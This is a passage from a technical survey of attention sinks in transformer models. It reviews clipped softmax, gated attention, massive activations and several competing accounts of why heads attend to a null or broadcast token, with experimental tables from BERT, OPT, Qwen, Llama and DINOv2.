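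A simplified example shows why the activations have to grow so much. Suppose a vector has 768 entries, BERT-base's width, and all of them have size 1 except one outlier. When the vector is rescaled to length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, an outlier of 10 becomes 9.4, one of 100 becomes 26.7, and one of 1,000 becomes 27.7. The last tenfold increase raises the value the head receives by only 4%.

Later experiments suggest that the third step is only one way to produce a large gap. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalization at the output of each block, which keeps large values out of the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. In a variant that also normalized the inputs of only the queries and keys, the largest activation was 92 and the sink rate was 42.0%. A model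 can therefore lose its outliers and keep its sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues measured outliers, so a drop in outliers in their results does not by itself show that there were fewer sinks.

### Clipped softmax

Their first remedy stretches the softmax weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from zero to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0 .$$

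Any softmax weight below $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$ becomes exactly zero. The best BERT model used $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$, so the cutoff was 0.024. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008, so all the weights become zero and the head writes nothing, without needing a null token or a large gap between logits. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which stops the outliers from growing.

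Clipped softmax therefore keeps the softmax formula but drops the requirement that the weights sum to one. The cutoff has to depend on the length of the text, because attention spread evenly over $T$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/T$. In a six-layer BERT, Bondarenko and colleagues found that $\gamma = -\alpha/T$ with $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 worked for all lengths from 32 to 256. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\zeta = 1$, the cutoff is $2/(T+2)$, about twice the even weight.

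They also tested each end of the clipping separately. Allowing only weights of exactly one, with $\zeta = 1.03$ and $\gamma = 0$, left BERT's 8-bit perplexity at 1,469. Allowing only weights of exactly zero, with $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, reduced it to 4.55. This is what we would expect if the outliers come from heads pushing attention weights toward zero.

### A gate on each head

The second remedy leaves the attention weights alone and multiplies the head output by a learned gate:

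$$o_i = \pi_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \pi_i = \sigma\big(G(x_i)\big).$$

Each head has its own small network $G$, which takes that head's share of the vector at position $i$ (64 of BERT's 768 numbers) and returns one number. In the simplest version, $G$ is a single linear layer with 65 parameters.

A head with both a null token and this gate has two off switches in a row. By the gate formula for sinks, its output is approximately

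$$o_i \approx \pi_i\,(1-a)\,\bar v_i ,$$

where $a$ is the sink's weight and $\bar v_i$ the average over the other tokens. Either factor can close the head, but the new one is easier to close. It takes $G(x_i) = -4.6$ to bring $\pi_i$ down to 0.01, however long the text is, while a sink needs a lead of 9.2 over just 100 equal competitors and more on longer texts. Closing the gate also shrinks the gradient that reaches the attention weights at that position, so there is little left to push them towards a sink.

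A model may not learn to use the gate, even if closing it is easier than forming a sink. When Bondarenko and colleagues initialized the gates almost fully open, the models ended up much like ordinary ones, with strong outliers and poor 8-bit performance. They suggest that training may need many steps to close a sigmoid gate that starts wide open. A sink could well form in the meantime.

### Results on BERT, OPT and a vision transformer

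They trained three small models from scratch with each remedy: BERT-base, OPT-125m (a left-to-right language model) and ViT-S/16 (a vision transformer). The largest activation is the biggest absolute value in an attention layer's output, averaged over validation data. The scores are perplexities for the language models, where lower is better, and ImageNet accuracies for ViT.

| Model | Attention | Score at full precision | Largest activation | Score at 8 bits |
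|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

The BERT result is large because 8 bits allow only 256 levels. If they must cover a range up to 735, they are at least 2.9 apart, and rounding erases differences between ordinary activations.

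Clipped softmax failed on OPT. The largest activation fell, but kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate, rose from 1,778 to 19,728, and 8-bit perplexity got worse. This comparison overstates the difference, because the clipped models also had weight decay on the scale parameters of their normalization layers and the ordinary model in the table did not. With the same weight decay, ordinary OPT had an 8-bit perplexity of 39.5, so clipping itself made little difference. The gate reduced 8-bit perplexity to 16.0.

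Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for the failure. The causal mask may be part of it, though no one has tested this. In OPT, position $i$ sees only $i$ tokens, so spreading attention evenly gives each token a weight of $1/i$. At the strongest clipping they tried, $\gamma = -12/512$, that weight falls below the cutoff only from about position 44 onwards. Earlier positions would still need a sink to do nothing. BERT has no causal mask, so every position sees the whole text.

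The ViT results for the clipped and gated models also include the effect of an added normalization step. The researchers put it right after the model encodes the image patches, because outliers already appeared there. Normalization alone reduced the ordinary model's largest activation from 359 to 81 and raised its 8-bit accuracy to 79.6%. The gate alone reached 79.2%. With normalization in place, the gate improved little further, so ViT gives weaker support to the idea that outliers come from heads doing nothing.

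The gate also worked on larger OPT models, though less completely. At 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 and perplexity at 8-bit precision from 990 to 30, still more than twice the full-precision perplexity of 12.2.

### Which gates remove the sink

Two years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured attention to the first token directly. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared over 30 variants of two models: a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token.

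They tried gates at five places: on the queries, on the keys, on the values, on each head's output before the matrix $W_O$, and on the layer's output after $W_O$. Gates on queries or keys, or after $W_O$, barely changed perplexity. The best version sat on the head output, with a separate gate for every one of its dimensions:

$$o_i = \sigma(W_G\,x_i) \odot \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The following results are for the 15B model after 400 billion training tokens:

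| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
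| Head output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The variants that keep the sink are the most informative, because each lacks something an off switch needs. A gate shared by all heads cannot close one head and leave another open. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, not on the position attending to it, so it can create a null token but cannot silence the head at a particular position. A gate that is the same for every input cannot open for some inputs and close for others. The last variant gates each head separately and responds to the current position, but it can at most halve the output, and the sink barely changes.

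*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reached much the same conclusion about which gates replace the sink, using different data and its own 7B models. A gate computed from the current vector cut the sink rate from 46.0% to 4.5% with one gate per dimension and 6.4% with one per head, but only to 31.2% with a single gate for the whole layer. Gates that ignored the input left the rate between 41% and 44%.

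Part of the drop in attention sinks may come from the gate scaling down the head's output, rather than from the head closing. Gu and colleagues had shown that multiplying all attention weights by 0.1 reduces the sink rate by a factor of five, because it changes how the value matrix trains. A gate that averages 0.116 also shrinks the head's output, and in Qiu and colleagues' results, attention to the first token rises in the same order as the average gate value. However, scale alone can't easily explain why this attention jumps from 7.3% to 29.7% between average gates of 0.172 and 0.221, and the low averages may themselves result from heads closing at most positions. A model with a constant factor of about 0.1 on every head would separate the two explanations, but neither group reports one.

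Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, looked at what the gate removes in a trained model. They call Qiu and colleagues' explanation, that the gate filters out irrelevant context, largely phenomenological. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, they measured how much of the variation in head outputs tracked which positions attend to a sink, before and after the gate. The gate cut the raw strength of all patterns of variation by about 95%, sink-related or not. After the researchers put all dimensions on the same scale, the patterns tied most closely to sinks kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%.

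The gate acts more strongly on sink-related output, but the difference nearly vanished (96% against 99%) when Kim and colleagues replaced the per-dimension gates with their average. They therefore measured mostly the filtering of individual dimensions, not the closing of whole heads. A per-head gate still removes most of the sink, so filtering by dimension can't be essential to removing it.

### Better scores are a separate effect

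Qiu and colleagues' gate also improved the model, but this is not evidence for the no-op hypothesis, because the gate would help even if no head ever needed to do nothing. In ordinary attention, there is no nonlinearity between the value matrix and $W_O$, so the two act as one matrix, whose rank can't exceed the head's width. A gate between them adds a nonlinearity and lets the head express more functions.

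Their experiments separate the two effects fairly well. The gate that never falls below 0.5 kept the sink but still gave about half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847. Normalization gives the output a roughly fixed length, so if anything it makes a no-op harder. Placing a gate after $W_O$, where it adds no nonlinearity between the two matrices, barely changed perplexity (6.017).

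Gates can also remove sinks with little or no improvement in predictions. In the 7B models of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the gates that removed sinks left perplexity at 10.0 or 10.1, compared with 10.1 for the baseline. Better predictions and fewer sinks therefore don't always occur together. The no-op hypothesis concerns only whether sinks disappear once heads have another way to write nothing.

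Gating gave consistent but modest gains. In the 15B model, the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose from 58.8 to 60.8, and the score on grade-school math rose from 52.9 to 55.3. Adding more heads or experts added at least as many parameters as most of the gates and helped less. A per-head gate needed 1.6 million extra parameters and reduced perplexity by 0.23, while 16 additional query heads needed 201 million and reduced it by 0.07. In the 1.7B model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate reduced perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13.

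The gate also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 48-layer version of the 1.7B model at twice its usual learning rate, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. In a longer run with larger batches, only the ungated model diverged at the high learning rate. They attribute the added stability to smaller activations, which cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit training. Normalizing block outputs also restored convergence, so the benefit does not depend on removing sinks.

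The largest difference appeared on long texts. After training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encodings, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that changing the position encodings disturbs the logit gaps on which sinks depend but doesn't affect a gate computed from the current vector. This fits the view that a sink is a kind of gate that is easily disrupted, though the researchers offer no theory of it.

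### A gate computed from the value vectors

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, proposed a gate that targets the near-zero value itself:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, g_j\, v_j, \qquad g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j).$$

Their starting point is the mutual reinforcement between high attention and short value vectors that Guo and colleagues described. In ordinary attention, the gradient that reaches a value vector is

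$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i},$$

so the token with the most attention receives the strongest push to shrink. With the value gate, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i A_{ij}\,\big(g_j I + g_j(1-g_j)\,w\,v_j^{\top}\big)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}.$$

Both terms contain $g_j$, so once the gate on a sink closes, the push to shrink its value vector stops and the vector can keep a normal length.

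Bu and colleagues argue that this is better than computing the gate from the token's residual vector, as they say earlier work did. But their formula for that design also has a factor of $g_j$ in the gradient, so a closed gate protects the value vector there too. They also write the earlier gates as factors on the token being read. That is how the value gate in Qiu and colleagues' comparison works, but Bondarenko and colleagues' gate and Qiu and colleagues' best gate multiply the output at the position doing the reading.

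A value gate applies the same $g_j$ to token $j$ at every position that attends to it. It can make the token null without shrinking its value vector, but the head must still choose at each position whether to attend to that token. The no-op hypothesis would therefore predict that sinks persist, with a closed gate replacing the short value vector. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues' value gate left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

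Bu and colleagues got a different result in a toy experiment on Bigram-Backcopy, the task in which a head copies a character only after certain triggers. With the value gate, the start token's value vector kept an ordinary length, but attention also spread out, and no single token served as the sink. The head may have used several null tokens at once, since it almost never has to copy a trigger character and could safely close the gates on all those characters. The attention maps alone aren't enough to confirm this.

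In larger models they measured outliers but not sinks. BERT's 8-bit perplexity was 617 with ordinary attention, 4.67 with the gate computed from the residual vector and 4.64 with the value gate. For OPT-125m the figures were 43.8, 16.8 and 16.4. Adding extra tokens to the input for heads to attend to raised BERT's 8-bit perplexity to 914, while a learnable sink inside the attention mechanism reduced it to 4.79. An extra token's key still has to come from a normalized vector, so a large gap between attention scores may still require large activations. A sink inside the mechanism can avoid that, which fits the third step of the outlier account.

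### Adding a gate after training

A model that has already learned to use sinks gains less from a gate. Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B for 4,000 steps with a gate. They initialized the gate at one half and doubled it, so that it changed nothing on average at the start. The largest activation was 51, compared with 79 after ordinary fine-tuning, and perplexity was slightly lower (29.2 against 29.5). They also penalized large feed-forward outputs in the gated run, so these differences can't be attributed to the gate alone.

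*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added gates to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning and got worse benchmark scores than with its own method of reducing sinks, which leaves the attention mechanism unchanged. The paper suggests that adding gates this late may disrupt representations the model has already learned. The no-op hypothesis predicts that a model trained with a gate doesn't need to form a sink, but it doesn't predict that a model with a working sink will stop using it once a gate is added, so such results don't count against the hypothesis.

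### Gates in released models

Several developers now build gates into large models. The conference version of Qwen's *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that the Qwen3-Next models use the paper's head-output gate. Sebastian Raschka's online explainer *gated attention* describes the published code, in which the matrix that produces the queries also produces the gate values. The model multiplies the attention result by the sigmoid of those values before applying $W_O$.

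The gate carried over to Qwen3.5. *ArchSpace* (2026), which trains models of the same design, describes a repeating block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated full-attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. The Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 softmax attention layers. *SlimQwen* (2026), a study of shrinking Qwen models, gives the formula for a simpler version of the gate, with one per head.

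*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, describes consistent improvements from replacing an unbounded gate on the output of the DeltaNet layers with a sigmoid gate. These layers normalize their output before the gate, so the gate is the main way to make the output small. However, they don't use softmax, so the gate can't be a response to the requirement that softmax weights sum to one.

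Outside Alibaba, Arcee AI uses the per-dimension gate in all three of its Trinity models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026) cite Qiu and colleagues' findings on sinks, activations and long texts, and name training stability as a key reason for using the gate. All three models finished training without a loss spike. But Trinity also normalizes queries, keys and block outputs and uses a different optimizer, so it's unclear whether the gate kept training smooth.

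These releases show that gated attention works at scale, but they add little evidence about sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues' measurements cover dense softmax attention, texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model of 15 billion parameters, which matches neither the architecture nor the context length of current systems. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even the full-attention layers become sparse late in training, and each query then attends only to selected blocks of the text. A sink measured in those layers could also depend on whether the selected blocks include the first token.

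## Sinks that do write something, and how to tell them from no-ops

Zeroing the first token's value vector in every head cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by a third, so at least some heads write something useful when they attend to that token. A sink with an ordinary-sized value vector is called a broadcast sink, because it adds nearly the same vector at every position that attends to it. In an attention map, it looks the same as a null token.

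Several other accounts of sinks compete with the no-op hypothesis or add to it. They differ mainly on the purpose of the sink's value vector.

### A sink that adds a constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, argue that sinks supply a bias, a constant vector that the model adds regardless of the text. Their evidence starts with a few very large values in the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a short text produces about 40,000 values, of which at most four are this large. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The large values always occur in the same two entries of the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and these tokens also receive most of the attention.

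Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average over 100 other texts left it at 4.88. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations, but they carry no information about the particular text.

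They also split the attention output of Llama 2 7B into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts, as one would expect of a bias.

The no-op hypothesis can explain most of this too. The enormous activations feed the sink's key as well as its value. Zeroing them probably destroys the key, so attention leaves the sink and heads that had been writing almost nothing start to write. Li's similar experiment in Llama-3-8B removed nearly all attention to BOS. A near-zero value vector also adds the same thing at every position, so constancy alone can't distinguish a useful bias from a no-op. The two accounts differ on whether the constant vector is large enough to matter.

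Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, and the enormous activations disappeared. That result fits both a bias and a no-op, because the learned value could become either. Gu and colleagues later found that an extra key works just as well with its value fixed at zero.

Their results for image models support the bias account better. Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In four DINOv2 models, Sun and colleagues replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so what heads read from the registers hardly depends on the image.

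Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero and average tests on many more language models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
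| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the activations with their averages was harmless in every model, but the damage from zeroing them ranged from catastrophic to negligible. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing changed perplexity by less than 1%. Owen and colleagues found no clear property that separates the fragile models from the robust ones, but they noticed that damage tends to be worse where the activations rise sharply within the first few layers. In OPT and Phi-2 the activations build up gradually, so later layers may be able to restore them after they are zeroed once, where they first appear.

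### How the first token becomes the same vector in every text

Sun and colleagues ran their analysis without a BOS token, so the first token was an ordinary word such as "Summer". *What Makes Position Zero Special* explains how different first words can all supply the same vector.

Under a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself. Its attention output is a single value vector, whereas every other position averages several, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. *What Makes Position Zero Special* models value vectors as having length one and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common direction. For attention weights $p_k$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

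$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_k p_k^2 .$$

At the first position, the sum of squared weights is one, so the output has length one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over ten tokens, the output's typical length is 0.57. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the position 64 tokens later.

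The feed-forward layers in the first two blocks respond to this difference by adding a very long vector, always in nearly the same direction, at the first position. This vector is much larger than the token's own contribution. Normalization then removes the length and keeps the direction, so later layers receive almost the same input at that position for any first word.

The paper confirmed this by removing BOS from models that normally use it and computing the first token's sink rate with and without the first two layers:

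| Model | BOS | Sink rate, all layers | Sink rate, third layer onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removed | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Present | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Removed | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Present | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Removed | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The Llama models need BOS to form a sink only in the first two layers. Mistral never learned to form a sink from position alone, which the paper attributes to training with sliding-window attention, where the first token soon falls outside the window. Removing BOS lowered Mistral's loss on these short texts from 2.44 to 2.39. Its heads may have used other tokens as sinks, since Sun and colleagues also found enormous activations in Mistral on delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

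Before the first token becomes this fixed vector, a head that attends to it reads a particular word. This may be part of why zeroing the first token's value in every head hurt Qwen3-8B so much. Qwen models have no BOS, and in the related Qwen3-4B the sink begins only after layer 7. An early-layer head that attends to the first token may simply be reading which word it is.

The paper also tried to make the first token a cleaner sink by reserving a few entries of the residual stream for it at every layer and giving all other tokens the rest. In models of about a billion parameters, this raised the sink rate from 54% to 71% and the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6. Gated attention reduced the sink rate to 0.5% and also raised the average score to 54.6. The equal gains would be expected if a good sink and a gate both let a head do nothing, but the two changes could also help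 for unrelated reasons.

### Sinks that tag groups of tokens

One sink per text should be enough to switch heads off, but sinks can also appear later in the text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that these later sinks mark groups of tokens. A sink first "catches" the attention of the tokens after it. The head then adds the sink's value vector to each of these tokens as a "tag" and "releases" them into the residual stream, where a later layer can use the tag to tell which tokens belong together.

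They illustrate this with a task in which the model must average only the numbers after a separator. Each number $x$ becomes the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator becomes $(0, -s)$ for some large $s$. The second entry is the tag.

An example is the sequence 2, 1, separator, 1, 3, with $s = 20$. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The last number scores 20 with the separator and at most 10 with any number, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The value matrix copies the tag with its sign flipped, so the tag of each number after the separator rises by 20, from −1 to 19. Numbers before the separator can attend only to numbers, so their tags rise by 1, to 0. The separator attends to itself and also ends at 0.

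In the second layer, the score is the product of the two tags. The last position scores about 361 with each of the two tagged numbers and 0 with everything else, so it averages 1 and 3 and outputs roughly 2.

The separator here is a sink with a very long value vector, the opposite of a null token. Zhang and colleagues say the averaging task requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that particular parameter values solve it, so other solutions may exist.

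Their evidence from a real model comes from Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and projecting its outputs onto their main directions of variation separates the tokens by which sink they attend to. The same grouping appears in the input to the feed-forward network in layer 17. This is suggestive, but tokens that attend to different sinks also sit in different parts of the text, which could produce a similar grouping by itself.

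They also compressed the model by removing half its weights. Methods that lost some of the sinks fell further behind on MMLU as more worked examples, which a model has to keep apart, were added to the prompt. With one method, extra examples didn't help at all. But compression damages many other things, so it isn't clear that the loss of tags was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues think the no-op and bias accounts are probably right about the first token, and they propose tagging as an explanation for the later sinks that vary with the text.

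### Sinks as a way of rescaling everything else

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the researchers behind Qwen's gated attention, connects attention sinks to what it calls residual sinks. These are a few fixed entries of the residual stream that are large for nearly every token, not only the first.

Both kinds of outlier act through a normalization step. In the earlier example of a 768-entry vector with one outlier of 100, normalization shrinks the ordinary entries from 1 to 0.27 and the outlier to 26.7. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. In one model, that weight was as low as 0.004 for the outlier entry, which would reduce it to about 0.1, so the outlier's main effect would be to shrink the other entries.

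An attention sink also rescales a head's output in softmax attention, as the gate formula for a null token shows, so the rescaling account and the no-op hypothesis describe the same mechanism. The rescaling account focuses on adjusting the size of the output, with a closed head as the extreme case.

To find out whether models need rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained variants of a model with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens:

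| Variant | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Normalization layers replaced by a tanh function | 73 | 2.216 |
| The same, with gates on attention and after the tanh | 53 | 1.969 |

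Clipping at 100 made training fail without a gate, but a gated model tolerated clipping at 10 with a loss of only 0.003. This supports the idea that the outliers serve a function that a gate can take over. It doesn't show that this function is to let heads do nothing, because a gate can also be partly open.

Residual sinks need an explanation other than the no-op hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a built-in sink in each head and no enormous activations on its first token, yet it has residual sinks. Models that use linear attention, which has no softmax, also have them. Qiu and colleagues say that they did not investigate why rescaling is necessary.

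### Why idle heads might help a deep model

Attention averages information across tokens, and many layers of averaging can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that idle heads help limit it.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$'s input vector can affect token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers. They bound this by

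$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{i,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_1,k_2}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{k_{L-1},j},$$

where $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each factor $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention between two positions over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the positions are the same. A path is one route that the change could take from token to token.

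If every head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, the weights between the other tokens are ten times smaller than they would be without the sink. A two-hop path between those tokens then has a hundredth of the weight. A change in a later token can't spread through the first token either, because the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones.

Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in Gemma 7B's input with a near-synonym, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further without BOS, but some of that increase may come from removing BOS impairing the model. Gemma depends on BOS, and in a small model that they trained with BOS always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

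The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention on average is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models trained on the same number of tokens reached similar losses, but those trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks were much more common in those trained on longer texts. But larger models also have many more heads (1,024 in the smallest Llama and 16,128 in the largest). If the extra heads are more specialized, they would have nothing to do more often, which would raise the share of heads with strong sinks even if mixing did no harm.

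The over-mixing account complements the no-op hypothesis by explaining why a model benefits from heads that idle by attending to a null token. But it doesn't require the sink's value vector to be near zero. If the first token's value vector were long but the same in every text, attending to it would still keep changes from spreading between tokens.

### Two toy tasks and two measurements

Fesser and colleagues studied this distinction by training small models on two tasks, one that calls for a no-op and one that calls for a broadcast. They then used the results to analyze sinks in large vision transformers. They report no results on large language models.

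The no-op task mentioned earlier, called conditional damping, requires a head to output zero for vectors that point along a fixed direction and reproduce all others. For their interventions, Fesser and colleagues used a close variant with a spare token that the head could attend to freely. The head put 99.3% of its attention on this token at positions that needed a no-op, and 1.2% at the others.

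In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers must find the vector that points furthest along a fixed direction, rotate it, and add the result at every position. The source, the token holding that vector, differs from one sequence to the next. It became a sink, and its value vector was as long as those of other tokens.

These solutions suggested two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other values in the head, which is close to zero for a no-op and ordinary for a broadcast. The other is the stable rank of the update $U$, the matrix whose rows are the head's outputs at each position:

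$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}.$$

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If every position receives a multiple of the same vector, only one singular value is nonzero, so the stable rank is 1. The broadcast layer had a stable rank of about 1.

A low-rank output is not enough to identify a broadcast, because a no-op's output can also have a rank near 1. This happens when a head puts nearly all its weight on a sink whose value vector is short but nonzero, so that vector makes up most of the tiny output. The length of the sink's value vector is the main way to tell a broadcast from a no-op.

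### Two clusters in DINOv2

Fesser and colleagues applied both measurements to every sink they detected in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer trained without labels. The sinks fell into two clusters. One, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank about 1. OpenAI's CLIP image model also had both kinds.

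Sinks were specific to certain heads. In a smaller DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one. The sink token also changed with depth, from the [CLS] token in early layers to image patches in later ones. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that sinks had received. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group looked like broadcasts.

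### Swapping the sink's value

To find out what a sink contributes, Fesser and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed and replaced only the sink's value vector. In a separate test, they removed attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. In the toy models, this had the following effect on the mean squared error:

| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, second layer |
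|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Sink value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 | 2.27 |

The fourth row is essential for the no-op task. If zeroing the sink's value changes nothing, the sink may be a null token, or the head may not matter. Giving the sink an ordinary value rules out the second explanation, because the same attention weights then produce a large, harmful update. The third row adds little for this task, because the spare token is the same in every sequence, so the swap changes nothing.

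In the broadcast task, the third row shows that the sink carries specific content. After the swap, the output was wrong for its own sequence but close to the right answer for the other one, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence changed the output by about as much but didn't bring it closer to that answer.

The pretrained vision transformers gave a similar result for no-op sinks. Zeroing the value, replacing it with the head's average sink value, or taking the sink value from another image barely changed the final patch vectors. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink changed them much more.

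Zeroing a broadcast sink's value or removing the attention to it changed the final vectors substantially. Replacing the value with the head's average value, or with a sink value from another image, did far less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value. So in these models the broadcast sinks mostly add the same vector for every image, as the bias account describes. The toy broadcast task, in which a sink passes on content from the input, seems to be a poor model of them. Fesser and colleagues say that broadcast in the tested heads need not carry information about the image.

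### What a gate does to each kind of sink

If gates replace no-ops only, they should remove null tokens and leave broadcast sinks alone. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads (the ViT-L design) with and without the output gate that Qwen uses. They also tried a separate pathway that pools information from all tokens into one vector and adds it everywhere, together with a penalty on attention outputs that are the same at every position. They counted a head as having a sink on an image if at least 90% of positions gave half or more of their attention to the same token:

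| Variant | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

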